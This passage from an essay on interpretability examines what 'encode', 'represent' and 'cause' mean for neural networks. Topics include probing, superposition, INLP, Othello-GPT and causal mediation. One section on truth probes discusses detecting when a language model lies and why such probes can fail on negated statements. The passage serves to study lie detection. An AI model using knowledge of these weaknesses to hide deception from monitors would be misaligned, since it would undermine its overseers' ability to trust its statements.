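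Pimentel and colleagues objected that this penalises probes for being good. If probing measures mutual information, every probe gives a lower bound,

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − (the probe's average log loss)

and the best probe gives the tightest one, however complex it is. On this view there is no difference between a layer that contains grammatical structure and a probe that has learned the task. They also saw no reason to punish memorisation, which is part of knowing a language.

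The objection is correct if "encode" means "carry information", but then there is little reason to probe. Pimentel and colleagues accepted this, and recommended that researchers study how easy information is to extract. In their own experiments, they compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. Since BERT's vectors identify the word, they must contain at least as much information about its part of speech as fastText's do. But in six of eleven languages the estimates were higher for fastText, because the probes had failed to extract all the information in BERT's vectors.

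Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, put the reader into the definition. One first chooses a family V of models that the reader may use, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty that remains is then the lowest average log loss that any member of V can achieve:

H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y)

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

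Here f[x](y) is the probability that the model f gives to the right answer y after seeing x, and H_V(Y) is the lowest loss without seeing x. (Strictly, the minimum is a limit that models in V may approach but never reach.) If V contains every possible function, I_V is the mutual information. If V is smaller, processing x can increase I_V. Xu and colleagues give the example of decrypting a message, which doesn't increase the mutual information but greatly increases how much a human reader can use.

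For linear probes, the usable information about the XOR is zero bits before the MLP and one bit after it. It is zero before the MLP even though a linear probe there can be right in three of the four cases. The probe's scores in favour of the right answer always sum to zero over the four cases, so higher scores in some cases are offset by lower scores in others. Log loss penalises a confident mistake more than it rewards an equally confident success, so the probe does best by answering "50%" every time.

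Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, applied this to a problem with baselines. If a layer contains the part of speech only for ambiguous words, such as "love", which can be a noun or a verb, a probe on that layer will do worse than one on the plain word vectors, because most words are not ambiguous. Subtracting the baseline would then make the amount the layer encodes look negative. They instead trained one probe on the word vector and the layer together and another on the word vector alone, and took the difference. With ordinary subtraction, ELMo's first layer led its second by 0.04 bits for part of speech (0.20 against 0.16). With conditional probing it led by 0.02 (0.22 against 0.20), so half of the second layer's apparent loss was information that the word vectors already supplied.

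Other proposals from these years measure the reader's effort directly. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, count the bits needed to transmit the labels, including the cost of describing the probe, and *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) limits the data that the probe can learn from. All of them require choosing a reader, or at least what counts as easy for a reader. Hewitt and colleagues treat that choice as a hypothesis about the format. This seems the right way to read any sentence with "encode" that rests on a probe. For example, "layer 2 encodes the part of speech" leaves out the choice of a linear reader, which is explicit in "linear probes can extract the part of speech from layer 2".

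### Probing in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now probe much larger models, but Barez and colleagues still present control tasks and selectivity as the standard check on a probe's accuracy. However, researchers now design the control around the shortcut they suspect.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching a state from a model's written-out reasoning would succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the paper also trained probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The original probes outscored these controls in all 50 comparisons, by an average of 0.284 in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The states therefore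 contain some information besides position that predicts success, but this comparison does not show what that information is.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled the labels in ten ways for each of three training runs. On a task of tracking whether a count is odd or even, the control probes' accuracy stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 50%, while the real probes reached at least 99.97%. Such repetition is worthwhile. Zhou and Srikumar (2021) found in *DIRECTPROBE* that the accuracy of the same type of probe could vary by about 8% between training runs, more than many reported differences between layers.

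*Beyond Decodability* (2026) reverses the usual probe by predicting a layer's activations from the properties, as neuroscientists have long done with brain recordings. This measures how much of the activations a property accounts for, which an ordinary probe doesn't show because it can succeed even when that share is tiny.

### Finding what wrote it

Researchers can show that a component wrote a property into the residual stream by applying the same kind of probe before and after it. In the toy "Nobel Peace" network, no probe at "Peace" can detect whether the previous word was "Nobel" until the attention head has acted. In the XOR example, linear probes can classify three of the four cases correctly before the MLP adds its output and all four afterward. Ablating the MLP reduces the number to three again.

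Without such a comparison, a high score may have nothing to do with training. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) reports that a linear probe could recover the value of one input unit from the second-to-last layer of an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. The random weights had not scrambled the input enough to hide that value. Probes can also recover a property from a trained network when training put no pressure on the network to compute it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, describes a study in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained networks on data where a property did not help with the task, and probes could still learn to predict the property from the activations.

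A before-and-after comparison identifies the component, but if that were all we knew, "encodes" in "the MLP encodes the XOR" would still be a filler term. The formula in the table's last column supplies the missing detail and lets us check each case by hand.

### Directions, sums and superposition

Most researchers who use linear probes have a specific format in mind. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents concepts as directions and combines them by addition. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, state it as

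h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

where h is an activation vector and each c is the vector for one concept. In an example from McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, if "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], then "dogs jump" is [2.6, 1.5].

Superposition is the further idea that a network can fit in more concepts than it has dimensions. A space has only as many directions at right angles to each other as it has dimensions, but a network could use more directions that interfere slightly, provided that few concepts occur together. For example, take three vectors of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart, each standing for a concept. The dot product of any two is −½. If only the first concept is present, the activation vector's dot products with the three vectors are 1, −½ and −½, so counting a concept as present when its dot product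 is positive gives the right answer for all three. The same rule works when two concepts are present, because the dot products are then ½, ½ and −1. When all three are present, the vectors cancel, and the result is the same as if none were present. High-dimensional spaces have far more directions that are nearly at right angles, so the interference can be much smaller. Superposition would help to explain why single neurons respond to unrelated concepts, and it is why researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for the underlying directions.

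The linear representation hypothesis is a claim about format, and it could be false, because networks compute nonlinear functions and nothing guarantees that they encode information linearly. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) gives two alternatives, that individual neurons hold the information or that it lies in arbitrary nonlinear subspaces. Zhou and Srikumar found that linear boundaries could perfectly separate the parts of speech in the training data for four of five models, but not quite for the fifth, RoBERTa-large.

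Word order is a more serious difficulty. If a sentence's vector is the sum of its words' vectors, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same vector. Both recent papers propose that networks instead bind each word to its role. In a tensor product representation, the network multiplies every entry of a word's vector f by every entry of its role's vector r to form a matrix f ⊗ r, then adds up the matrices for all the words. If the role vectors are [1, 0] for subject and [0, 1] for object, the first column of the sum is the subject's vector and the second is the object's, so swapping cats and dogs swaps the columns.

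Zhang and McCoy fitted such representations to sentences like "the actor will see the chef". After a linear transformation, the representations accounted for over 60% of the variance in three language models, and over 90% in three models designed to produce sentence vectors. McCoy and colleagues edited the activations for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" to move "clever" from the subject's role to the object's, and the network then behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. Their method also works for combinations of word and role it was not fitted to. This counts against keeping the simple sum by giving "cats as subject" a direction unrelated to that of "cats as object", which would require a separate direction for every combination. The evidence so far comes from sentences and tasks with a fairly fixed structure, and a good part of the variance in the language models is still unexplained.

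A format can also be curved. Suppose a network places the seven days of the week at equal distances around a circle. A linear probe can pick out any one day, because a straight line can separate any point from the other six. Someone who saw only the probes' scores might conclude that each day has an independent direction, and would miss that rotating by a seventh of a turn leads from any day to the next. Linear probes also work on tensor products, so their success does not show that the network merely adds up concepts.

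### A layer that computes on encrypted contents

Encrypted data can carry information without making it easy to extract. Suppose a layer holds a random key bit k and a scrambled bit c, which is the XOR of k and a secret bit m. Then m is the XOR of c and k, as in the earlier example. The layer carries one full bit about m, but linear probes can use none of it.

If the layer holds two secret bits, each scrambled with its own key, the network can XOR the two scrambled bits and XOR the two keys. The first result is the XOR of the two secrets, scrambled with the second result as its key. The network has thus computed with both secrets without unscrambling either of them.

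*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses homomorphic encryption, which allows arbitrary calculations on encrypted data. Each step produces an encrypted result, and decrypting it gives what the same step would have produced on the original data. Whether a network layer that computes this way "encodes" the original data depends on what the word means. The layer carries the data, and someone with the key can extract it, but a linear probe cannot. The example also shows that a failed probe is poor evidence that a property plays no part in a computation.

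No one has suggested that language models learn to encrypt their activations. Lampinen and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical purposes, and they think similar practical limits may push learning systems towards simpler formats. That is some reason to try simple probes first, but not a reason to use only simple probes.

### Equal accuracy, unequal variance

Researchers also say that a layer encodes one property "more strongly" than another. The usual measure is the share of activation variance that each property accounts for. Suppose a layer has two coordinates, 3a and b, where a and b are independent random bits. The first coordinate has nine times the variance of the second, so a accounts for 90% of the total and b for 10%. But a linear readout can recover both bits perfectly by dividing the first coordinate by three and leaving the second unchanged.

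Lampinen, Chan and Hermann found that trained networks develop this kind of imbalance by themselves. They trained small networks to report two properties of a list of 32 bits. The easy property was the value of one bit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The networks reported both perfectly on new inputs, and the last layer had to read off a yes or no for each. Yet the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance in the second-to-last layer, and the hard one for about 5%.

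Part of the reason is that networks learn the easy property first. Training the hard property first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Another reason is that a network can compute a nonlinear property in several ways. It can compute the XOR of two bits as "either but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and each way leaves different intermediate results in the activations. The variance from the computation then spreads over many patterns.

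A researcher who plotted the two directions of greatest variance would see two neat clusters, one for each value of the easy property, and almost no sign of the hard one. Lampinen and colleagues warn that causal experiments do not fully correct this, because people tend to intervene on directions already found by variance-based methods. They saw similar biases in transformers and image networks, although in the 2024 experiments the bias shrank or reversed for some combinations of architecture and task. In the small network, "the layer mainly encodes the easy property" is true if "encodes" refers to variance, but the layer carries one full bit of information about each property, and the network outputs both without error.

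## What "represent" adds

A researcher who says that a layer represents sentiment usually means that its activations stand in for the sentiment in the network's own processing, not just that a probe can extract it. Anything the network does in response to the sentiment then depends on those activations, which can be wrong. For example, a negative review might produce the activations that normally go with positive reviews, and the network would continue the text as if the review were positive.

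Machine-learning researchers also call any intermediate activation a "representation", regardless of what it does. In that sense every layer represents its input by definition, so the word adds nothing to an explanation.

### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the internal state that does the representing, from its content, what the state represents. On a street map, the printed lines are vehicles and the streets are their content. In a network, the vehicle might be a direction in activation space, and the content might be that the text is in French.

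Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" both for things in the input and for things inside the network. Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, collects examples from two papers. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that "features are connected by weights", which can only be true of things inside a network. But they also wrote about neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", which are parts of dogs. In a 2022 paper on superposition, Elhage and colleagues described neurons that respond to a single feature, which puts the feature in the input, but elsewhere they described features as directions.

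The ambiguity of "feature" can make it unclear how much researchers have found out. Templeton and colleagues located a "Golden Gate Bridge feature" in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. When they held it at ten times its normal maximum value, the model brought up the bridge where it otherwise would not have, and even claimed to be the bridge. They had found a vehicle, but they would need different evidence to show whether its content is that bridge, famous bridges, or San Francisco. It is clearer to call the vehicle a feature direction and the content a property.

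### Turning representation into experiments

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three criteria. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information to perform its task, and if an activation vector could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than a strict definition, and describes an experiment for each criterion.

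The information criterion needs only a probe that predicts the property accurately on new inputs.

To test for use, we have to remove the information and see whether the network does worse. Suppose a language model continues "The man with the children" with "is" (99%) rather than "are" (1%), and we think it uses a layer's information about whether the subject is singular. The trouble is that nobody knows how the later layers read this information. Harding's solution is to train many probes as stand-ins for the later layers, keeping to kinds that those layers could plausibly resemble, such as small linear ones. An intervention a on the activation vector h then has to satisfy two conditions:

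H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)) for every successful probe g for the property

D(f(h) ‖ f(a(h))) ≈ 0 for every successful probe f for any other property

H is the entropy of a probe's predictions, so the first line requires every probe for the property to become less certain. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The second line, which Harding calls the control condition, requires the other probes to make the same predictions as before.

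The output must also get worse in the way we would expect. If the model now gives "is" and "are" 50% each, its output no longer reflects the subject's number. If it gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, the answer may be worse, but it still reflects a singular subject, so the intervention has probably disturbed something other than number.

The experiment for misrepresentation works in the other direction. Harding imagines that BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that somebody attributes the error to a layer representing "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, we change the layer's activations until all the part-of-speech probes move towards "noun", again without affecting the probes for other properties. If the explanation is right, BERT should be more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical. Patching in activations from a different sentence would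 be a weaker test, because we would first have to know that BERT represents the noun correctly there.

No one can train every possible probe or control for every other property, so real experiments only approximate these conditions. Harding accepts this and treats the evidence for a representation as a matter of degree.

### Why erasing a property may erase others

Iterative null space projection (INLP) is a popular method for removing a property from activations. Researchers train a linear probe for the property, remove the part of every activation vector that the probe uses, train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no linear probe succeeds. Harding argues that worse task performance after INLP doesn't show that the network was using the property, because INLP can violate the control condition.

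For example, suppose the activation vector is (2, −1) and the probe for number uses only the first coordinate. Another probe, which detects whether "man" is the subject of the sentence, adds 0.8 times the first coordinate to 0.6 times the second. Its score is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1, which means yes. INLP erases number by setting the first coordinate to zero. This also changes the other probe's score to −0.6, which means no. If the network then starts giving "is" and "are" similar probabilities, it may have lost the number of "man" or the information about which noun the verb should agree with.

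This happens whenever the two directions are not at right angles, as is normal in a network that uses superposition. Researchers who use INLP sometimes compare it with removing the same number of random directions. This comparison controls for how much they removed, but it would not separate two properties whose directions overlap.

INLP also removes more than the test requires. The number probe only has to become less certain, and a smaller change would disturb other properties less. Yet INLP does not remove everything. In the original INLP experiments, nonlinear probes could still recover the property.

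Harding suggests instead adjusting the vector in small steps, with a penalty for any change in the other probes' predictions. In the example, the vector (0, 1⅔) would work, because the number probe scores 0 and the subject probe still scores 1. The method protects only the properties that are probed for, but it makes experimenters list those properties.

### Do representations need errors and tasks?

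Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes conditions close to Harding's on information and use, but leaves out the one on misrepresentation. Harding includes it because correct representations should help explain a system's successes, and incorrect ones its failures. Yetman objects that neither kind explains a success or failure without the procedure that uses it. Someone with a perfect map of Toronto will reliably get lost if they always hold the compass the wrong way round, while a map that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else will reliably get a driver to their destination if they stay on the highways.

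These cases seem to count against Harding's experiment more than against her criterion. The criterion requires only that misrepresentation be possible, and the second map clearly misrepresents the side streets. But her experiment tests whether correcting the internal state improves the output, and it may not. If the later layers read a direction with its sign reversed, correcting the direction will make the output worse. Harding does say that misrepresentation usually, but not always, harms performance.

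Yetman also objects that Harding ties each representation to one task. A map of Toronto explains how its user gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, but also how they get between any other two places in the city. A claim that holds only for one task loses this generality. Yetman therefore asks whether the state enables robust behaviour related to the property, meaning behaviour that persists under small changes in conditions.

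But Yetman concludes that whether a behaviour counts as robust also depends partly on which task and environment we want to explain. In his example, BERT sometimes predicts whether one sentence follows from another based on whether they contain the same words. This rule works on many standard datasets but fails on "The doctor paid the lawyer" and "The lawyer paid the doctor". A researcher who follows either philosopher therefore has to say where they tested the representation. Testing it on several tasks would support the more general claim that Yetman wants.

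### Information, usability and use

Baker and colleagues distinguish four things people may require of a representation, without trying to settle on one definition: that it carries information, that the information is useful for the system's goals, that it is in a usable format, and that the system actually uses it. A representation can meet some of these requirements and not others. For example, when a rat is looking for food in a maze, the texture of the walls may be easy to read from its neurons but useless to the rat unless it considers climbing out.

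They then sort research into three levels. At Level 1, any state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. At Level 2, the information must be useful, in a usable format, or both. At Level 3, the state must affect what the system does. Common claims about networks fall at different levels:

| Claim | Typical evidence | Level |
|---|---|---|
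| A hidden layer is a representation of the text | The activations depend on the text | 1, information |
| The middle layers represent sentiment | A linear probe can extract it | 2, usable |
| Two networks represent images similarly | Images that are close together in one network's activations are close together in the other's | 2, usable |
| The activation at "Tower" represents the Eiffel Tower | Patching it into a prompt about the Colosseum changes "Rome" to "Paris" | 3, used |

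The grounds for calling a state a misrepresentation differ at each level. Someone who puts on prism glasses will at first reach to one side of an object. Their visual system may still carry as much information about the object's position as before, because the prisms shift everything in a regular way. Level 1 therefore gives us no grounds for saying that it misrepresents anything. At Level 2, we can call a state a misrepresentation once we assume a task. If we assume that a brain area's job is to detect faces, the area misrepresents an electrical outlet when it responds as it would to a face. At Level 3, we need evidence that the state caused a particular mistake.

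A higher level isn't always better. Someone who has memorised a phrase in a foreign language without understanding it has an internal state that does not yet affect how they respond to speakers of the language, but will once they learn the language. A researcher who studied only states in use would miss this state. But the levels do reveal claims that go beyond their evidence. When Baker and colleagues informally polled visitors to their poster at a 2024 neuroscience conference, some said they thought about representations at a higher level than they published on, and nobody reported the reverse.

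Even Level 3 evidence can leave open what an activation represents. The "Tower" patch shows that the network uses the activation, but the patch would have the same result if the activation stood for "something in Paris".

### What the frog's neurons represent

A frog snaps at any small, dark, moving object. Neuroscientists have known for decades that a brain region called the optic tectum responds to such objects and controls the snapping, so the frog clearly uses these neurons. But Baker and colleagues note that people still argue about whether the neurons represent food or small moving objects. They might also represent flies. All three nearly always occur together in a pond.

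When the frog snaps at a lead pellet, its neurons have misrepresented the pellet if they represent food, but not if they represent small dark moving things. We would have to decide which they represent before running Harding's experiment for misrepresentation, because otherwise we would not know how to correct the neurons' activity.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) traces the difficulty to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who called it the disjunction problem. Suppose that dogs usually cause a certain brain state, but a horse in poor light sometimes does too. We would like to say that the state represents dogs and misrepresents the horse. But it correlates even better with "a dog, or a horse in poor light", and if that is its content, it never misrepresents anything. Correlation alone therefore gives no reason to think that the state represents dogs rather than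 "a dog, or a horse in poor light".

Teleosemantic theories add function to information. They hold that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, and that its history determines this function. Frogs kept the habit of snapping at small dark moving things because those things tended to be flies, or to be nutritious, so snapping at a pellet counts as an error. The history fits both descriptions, so it doesn't settle whether the neurons represent flies or nutritious things.

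The standard objection is Donald Davidson's Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person that lightning creates by accident in a swamp. Swampman behaves exactly like the person but has no history, so on a strict version of the theory none of its brain states represents anything. A neural network has no evolutionary history either. Landau and Keren favour the philosopher Nicholas Shea's reply that learning and design can also supply functions. On this view, Swampman's states begin to acquire content as it learns from its successes and failures, and a network's states can acquire content through training.

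### Matching structures

Other theories base content on structural correspondence. A set of internal states corresponds to a set of things if we can pair them so that a relation between the states mirrors a relation between the things:

R(a, b) holds exactly when S(f(a), f(b)) holds

where f pairs each state with a thing. Rats have place cells, neurons that each respond most when the animal is in a particular location. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, so the pattern of shared activity mirrors the layout of the rat's surroundings.

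This relation is far too easy to satisfy. If we pair any ten activation vectors with any ten countries, and call two vectors "linked" when their countries share a border, the vectors correspond perfectly to a political map, but only because we defined "linked" that way. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, therefore asks for two further kinds of evidence. First, the system's processing must be sensitive to the relation between the states. If neurons differed in colour, their colours might happen to mirror something outside the brain, but nothing in the brain responds to the colour of neurons. Second, the system's success must depend on how well the relation matches the thing it is supposed to represent. If distances between patterns in a frog's brain happened to match distances between asteroids in another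 galaxy, the match would not help the frog catch prey.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found some evidence of sensitivity in language models. One model turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" by adding a vector. When the researchers added the same vector in other prompts, it turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", although it had no effect in 37% of cases. So the model may compute with the difference between a country's vector and its capital's.

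It is harder to show that success depends on a match with the world rather than with text. Abdou and colleagues found that language models arrange colour words somewhat as people perceive the colours. Williams points out that the models' success might depend on a match with how people write about colours, which itself resembles the colours. Williams illustrates the difference by imagining that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and the news spreads slowly. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but has succeeded if its task is to predict what people write. The first stage of a language model's training rewards predicting the next token, which favours the second description of the task. Many models are then trained further on people's ratings of their answers, which may favour the first.

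Structural correspondence may also explain why similar networks need not represent the same thing. Landau and Keren discuss the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, on which large models trained on different data develop increasingly similar activations because they all approximate the same reality. Researchers measure this similarity by comparing which inputs produce similar activations in each model. These measurements can show that two models have matching structures, but not what those structures represent. In a follow-up study, Gröger and colleagues found that many of the matches disappeared once they controlled for the greater number of chance correlations in larger models.

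### Representation as a modelling aid

Deflationary views hold that no hidden fact settles what the frog's neurons represent. The philosopher Frances Egan, for example, treats content as a gloss that scientists put on a computation to connect it to a task that interests them. A scientist studying how the frog's eye picks out targets will say that the neurons represent small dark moving things, while someone explaining how frogs stay alive will say that they represent food. Neither is mistaken, and the neurons do the same thing under both descriptions.

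Baker and colleagues are sympathetic to part of this. They think it matters much less what "really" counts as a representation once we see how many notions of representation scientists use, but that we can still ask whether a brain or network has the structure a given description attributes to it. Answering that question seems enough for most explanations of networks. A researcher who says that a direction represents the Eiffel Tower can be wrong about whether the direction responds to the tower, whether it also responds to the Louvre, and what the later layers do with it. Experiments can settle all three without a theory of content. The choice of theory matters when two candidate contents always occur together, or when someone wants to say that the network has made an error.

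### The board inside Othello-GPT

A network trained on a board game is a good test because we know exactly what there is to represent. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs, one playing black and the other white. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour.

Yetman describes how Li and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on millions of Othello games. Its training data contained only lists of moves, such as A4, E6, B3, and nothing about the rules or the board. At its best, 99.99% of the moves it predicted were legal. To test whether it had memorised move sequences, Li and colleagues trained it again on data missing a quarter of the possible game tree. It still made legal moves 99.98% of the time on ordinary games, so memorisation is unlikely to explain its performance.

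Good play does not prove that the network represents the board, because the network may just have learned habits that happen to produce good moves. Li and colleagues trained probes on the network's internal activations to classify each square as black, white or empty, and only nonlinear probes succeeded. Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that linear probes also succeeded when the squares were instead classified as "mine", "yours" or empty, where "mine" means that the disc belongs to the player about to move.

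The two sets of labels describe the same discs, but converting one into the other takes a calculation that no linear probe can do. For an occupied square:

| Whose disc? | Who moves next? | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Mine | Black | Black |
| Mine | White | White |
| Yours | Black | White |
| Yours | White | Black |

A disc is black if it is mine and black moves next, or if it is yours and white moves next. This is the earlier XOR example with the answers reversed. If a layer has one direction for "mine" and another for whose turn it is, a linear probe can read both but not the colour. The rules are the same for both players, so a network that works with "mine" and "yours" can find legal moves the same way on every turn.

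Nanda and colleagues then changed the board inside the network by adding a vector to the residual stream that switched a square from "yours" to "mine" or back. The predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. This is the evidence that Harding's use criterion requires, and it reaches Level 3. It also shows that misrepresentation is possible, since after the change the network predicts moves as if the square held the other player's disc.

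The experiment supports the structural account less directly. Othello-GPT has a state for each square, and changing a single state changes the moves it predicts. Evidence that it exploits a match with the board's layout would have to show that its processing depends on relations between these states, such as which of them correspond to squares in a line.

It is also unsettled whether the network represents a board or only patterns in lists of moves. The moves so far determine where every disc is, so any state that carries information about the board carries the same information about the list. This is a stricter version of the frog's problem, because a frog can be shown a pellet without a fly, but no game could produce a board position without the moves that led to it. The answer makes no difference to explaining which moves the network predicts, though. "The network represents the board"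 is a much shorter way to say which properties of the list matter, and it let the researchers predict what would happen when they altered a square.

Nanda and colleagues also found that, late in a game, the network often computes its next move before it has computed the board state. According to Yetman, this is because almost every empty square is a legal move by then, so the network can do without the board state. A probe could therefore find the board state in a layer too late to affect the move. This is a good reason to ask, as Harding does, whether the network uses a representation on each particular input, even if that representation explains behaviour across most of the game.

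### Probes for truth

Researchers can decide too early what a model represents, as the dispute over truth probes shows. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes on a language model's activations to tell true statements from false ones, and called their paper *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. If a direction in the model's activations represented truth, a monitor could compare the activation along that direction with what the model said.

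Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) ran the test on LLaMA 30b, using six sets of true and false statements. According to Yetman, the probes were right between 72.2% and 97.3% of the time. When the same probes were tried on negated versions of the statements, accuracy fell sharply, to below chance for some probes. Adding other negated statements to the training data did not solve the problem. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes were probably detecting some other property that correlated with truth in the original statements.

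Accuracy below chance is informative because a probe that detected nothing relevant would be right about half the time. Suppose a probe responds to whether "Paris" and "capital of France" belong together and ignores the word "not". If it classifies 90% of the plain statements correctly, it will classify only 10% of their negations correctly, because negating a statement reverses its truth but doesn't change the probe's output. Actual probes may be more complicated, but any probe that partly ignores negation will lose accuracy in this way.

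Yetman replies that a successful probe still shows that the activations carry information about truth, even if they do so through another property. Similarly, neurons early in the visual system respond to patterns of light, and the brain uses their responses as information about objects. This is a fair defence of "encode", but it doesn't much help someone who wants to detect lies, because the model's answers may contain the word "not", and the other property may not track truth in those answers.

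According to Williams and colleagues, Marks and Tegmark (2024) responded to the objection by building new datasets to deal with the failures of generalisation, and by intervening on the activations to check that they affected the model's outputs in the right way. That moved the evidence from Level 2 towards Level 3. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) set out four requirements for calling such a state a belief. It should be accurate, coherent (so that it does not mark both a statement and its negation as true), uniform across topics, and used by the model. They think states can meet these requirements to different degrees, which seems more helpful than asking whether a model simply has beliefs.

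A state could pass all the tests on ordinary facts and still stand for "what people generally write" rather than "what is true". Researchers can try to tell these apart by looking for true statements that most texts deny. The Othello case offered no way to separate its two candidates.

### Knowledge without a vehicle

The claims so far have each been about a particular vehicle, but some accurate descriptions of a system may not correspond to any vehicle. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, distinguishes a weak version of the linear representation hypothesis from a strong one. The weak version, which the essay considers well supported, is that networks represent some or many properties as directions. The strong version, that they represent all or nearly all properties this way, is much more speculative. If the strong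 version is true and each direction has a single meaning that people can understand by itself, a long enough list of directions would describe everything the network does. Some AI safety proposals depend on this because they involve listing all of a model's features and checking whether each is safe.

The essay gives several reasons for doubt. A network might have a direction that counts how many times it has repeated a step. The count would matter to the calculation but not correspond to any property of the text, so a researcher who looked only at which texts activate the direction would struggle to interpret it. A longer list can also be a worse explanation. A network that represents three colours and three shapes needs only six directions, but a method with room for more might list nine, one for each combination, which would hide the fact that the network combines colours with shapes.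 Even a correct entry, such as "It has an Arabic direction", explains little about how the network recognises Arabic, which it might do just by checking for letters of the Arabic alphabet.

A further reason comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explicit from tacit representation. A chess player might consult an inner statement of how knights move, but would also need to know how to apply it. If applying each statement required another, the series would never end. At some point the system must be built to do the right thing without consulting a statement. It then represents the rule tacitly, with no separate state that stands for it.

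Dennett describes a chess program that, according to a rival programmer, "thinks it should get its queen out early". The description is useful because it lets an opponent plan to chase the queen around the board. The program contains many explicit representations of pieces and positions, but none of them means "get the queen out early". The habit comes from how the program works as a whole.

A probe would not help much in finding out why. Probes predict properties that vary from one input to another. If the program has the same tendency in every game, that tendency has zero entropy, so no activation can carry information about it. A probe could learn to predict whether the queen will come out in a particular position, but that is a fact about the position and the coming move, not the program's preference. Explaining the preference would require finding the rules that produce it. For instance,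 the program might score positions by counting the squares its pieces attack. A queen in the open usually attacks more squares than any other piece, so moving her out would raise the score, and the program would do it early without representing a plan to do so.

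## What "cause" establishes

To show that a network uses a representation, as Harding's criterion requires, researchers change a component's activation and check whether the output changes. If it does, they say that the component "causes" the output, or that it "mediates", "drives" or "is responsible for" it. The evidence for these claims is usually better than the evidence for "encodes", because the network produces the output without help from an outside probe. But it may not show what the component does, or even whether it does anything when nobody intervenes.

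### Causes and interventions

A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down won't bring one on. The philosopher James Woodward's account of causation is based on this difference between predicting an outcome and changing it. As Millière and Buckner summarise it, X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of its values, while all other variables stay fixed. By this definition, air pressure is a cause of the needle's position, but not the other way round.

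The word "some" makes the definition easy to satisfy. Suppose a neuron has the value 0 on every text a model processes, but the model would answer in French if somebody set the neuron to 10. By Woodward's definition, the neuron is a cause of the model's choice of language, although it has never affected an answer. A claim about how the network normally works therefore needs not only a successful intervention but also evidence that the component's value varies without intervention and that this variation affects the output.

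### Total, indirect and direct effects

The effect of a patch is a difference between two runs:

effect = m(run with the activation replaced) − m(run without the replacement)

where m is some measure of the output, such as the probability of the right answer. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and others worked out how to separate the paths that an effect can take. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, applied this to language models. If x is an intact prompt, x* is a damaged copy of it, and h is a state inside the network, then

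total effect = m(x) − m(x*)

indirect effect through h = m(x*, with h from x) − m(x*)

direct effect = m(x, with h from x*) − m(x*)

The indirect, or mediated, effect is how much we recover by repairing only h. The direct effect is how much we recover by repairing the prompt while keeping h as it was in the damaged run, so it includes the effects of every path that avoids h. Meng and colleagues found direct effects too noisy to be informative and reported the total and indirect effects.

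These numbers are shares of a whole in some cases but not in others. Suppose the prompt changes from 0 to 1, h is three times the prompt, and the output is 2h plus the prompt. The total effect is 7, of which 6 goes through h and 1 bypasses it. But if the output is h multiplied by the prompt, the total effect is 3, while the effect through h and the effect that bypasses it are both zero, because changing either factor alone leaves the other at zero.

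### What the number leaves out

"h mediates the effect" means precisely that the indirect effect through h is not zero. This describes what happened to the output without naming any activity that produced it. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a causal mechanism as a function that turns causes into effects, and a patch reveals only one value of that function. Suppose that changing h from 0 to 1 raises a score from 0 to 1. The score might equal h, or h², or it might be 1 whenever h is above ½ and 0 otherwise. Setting h to 2 would then give a score of 2, 4 or 1. "h drives the score" is true in all three cases, so it is a filler term if someone offers it as an explanation of how the score is produced.

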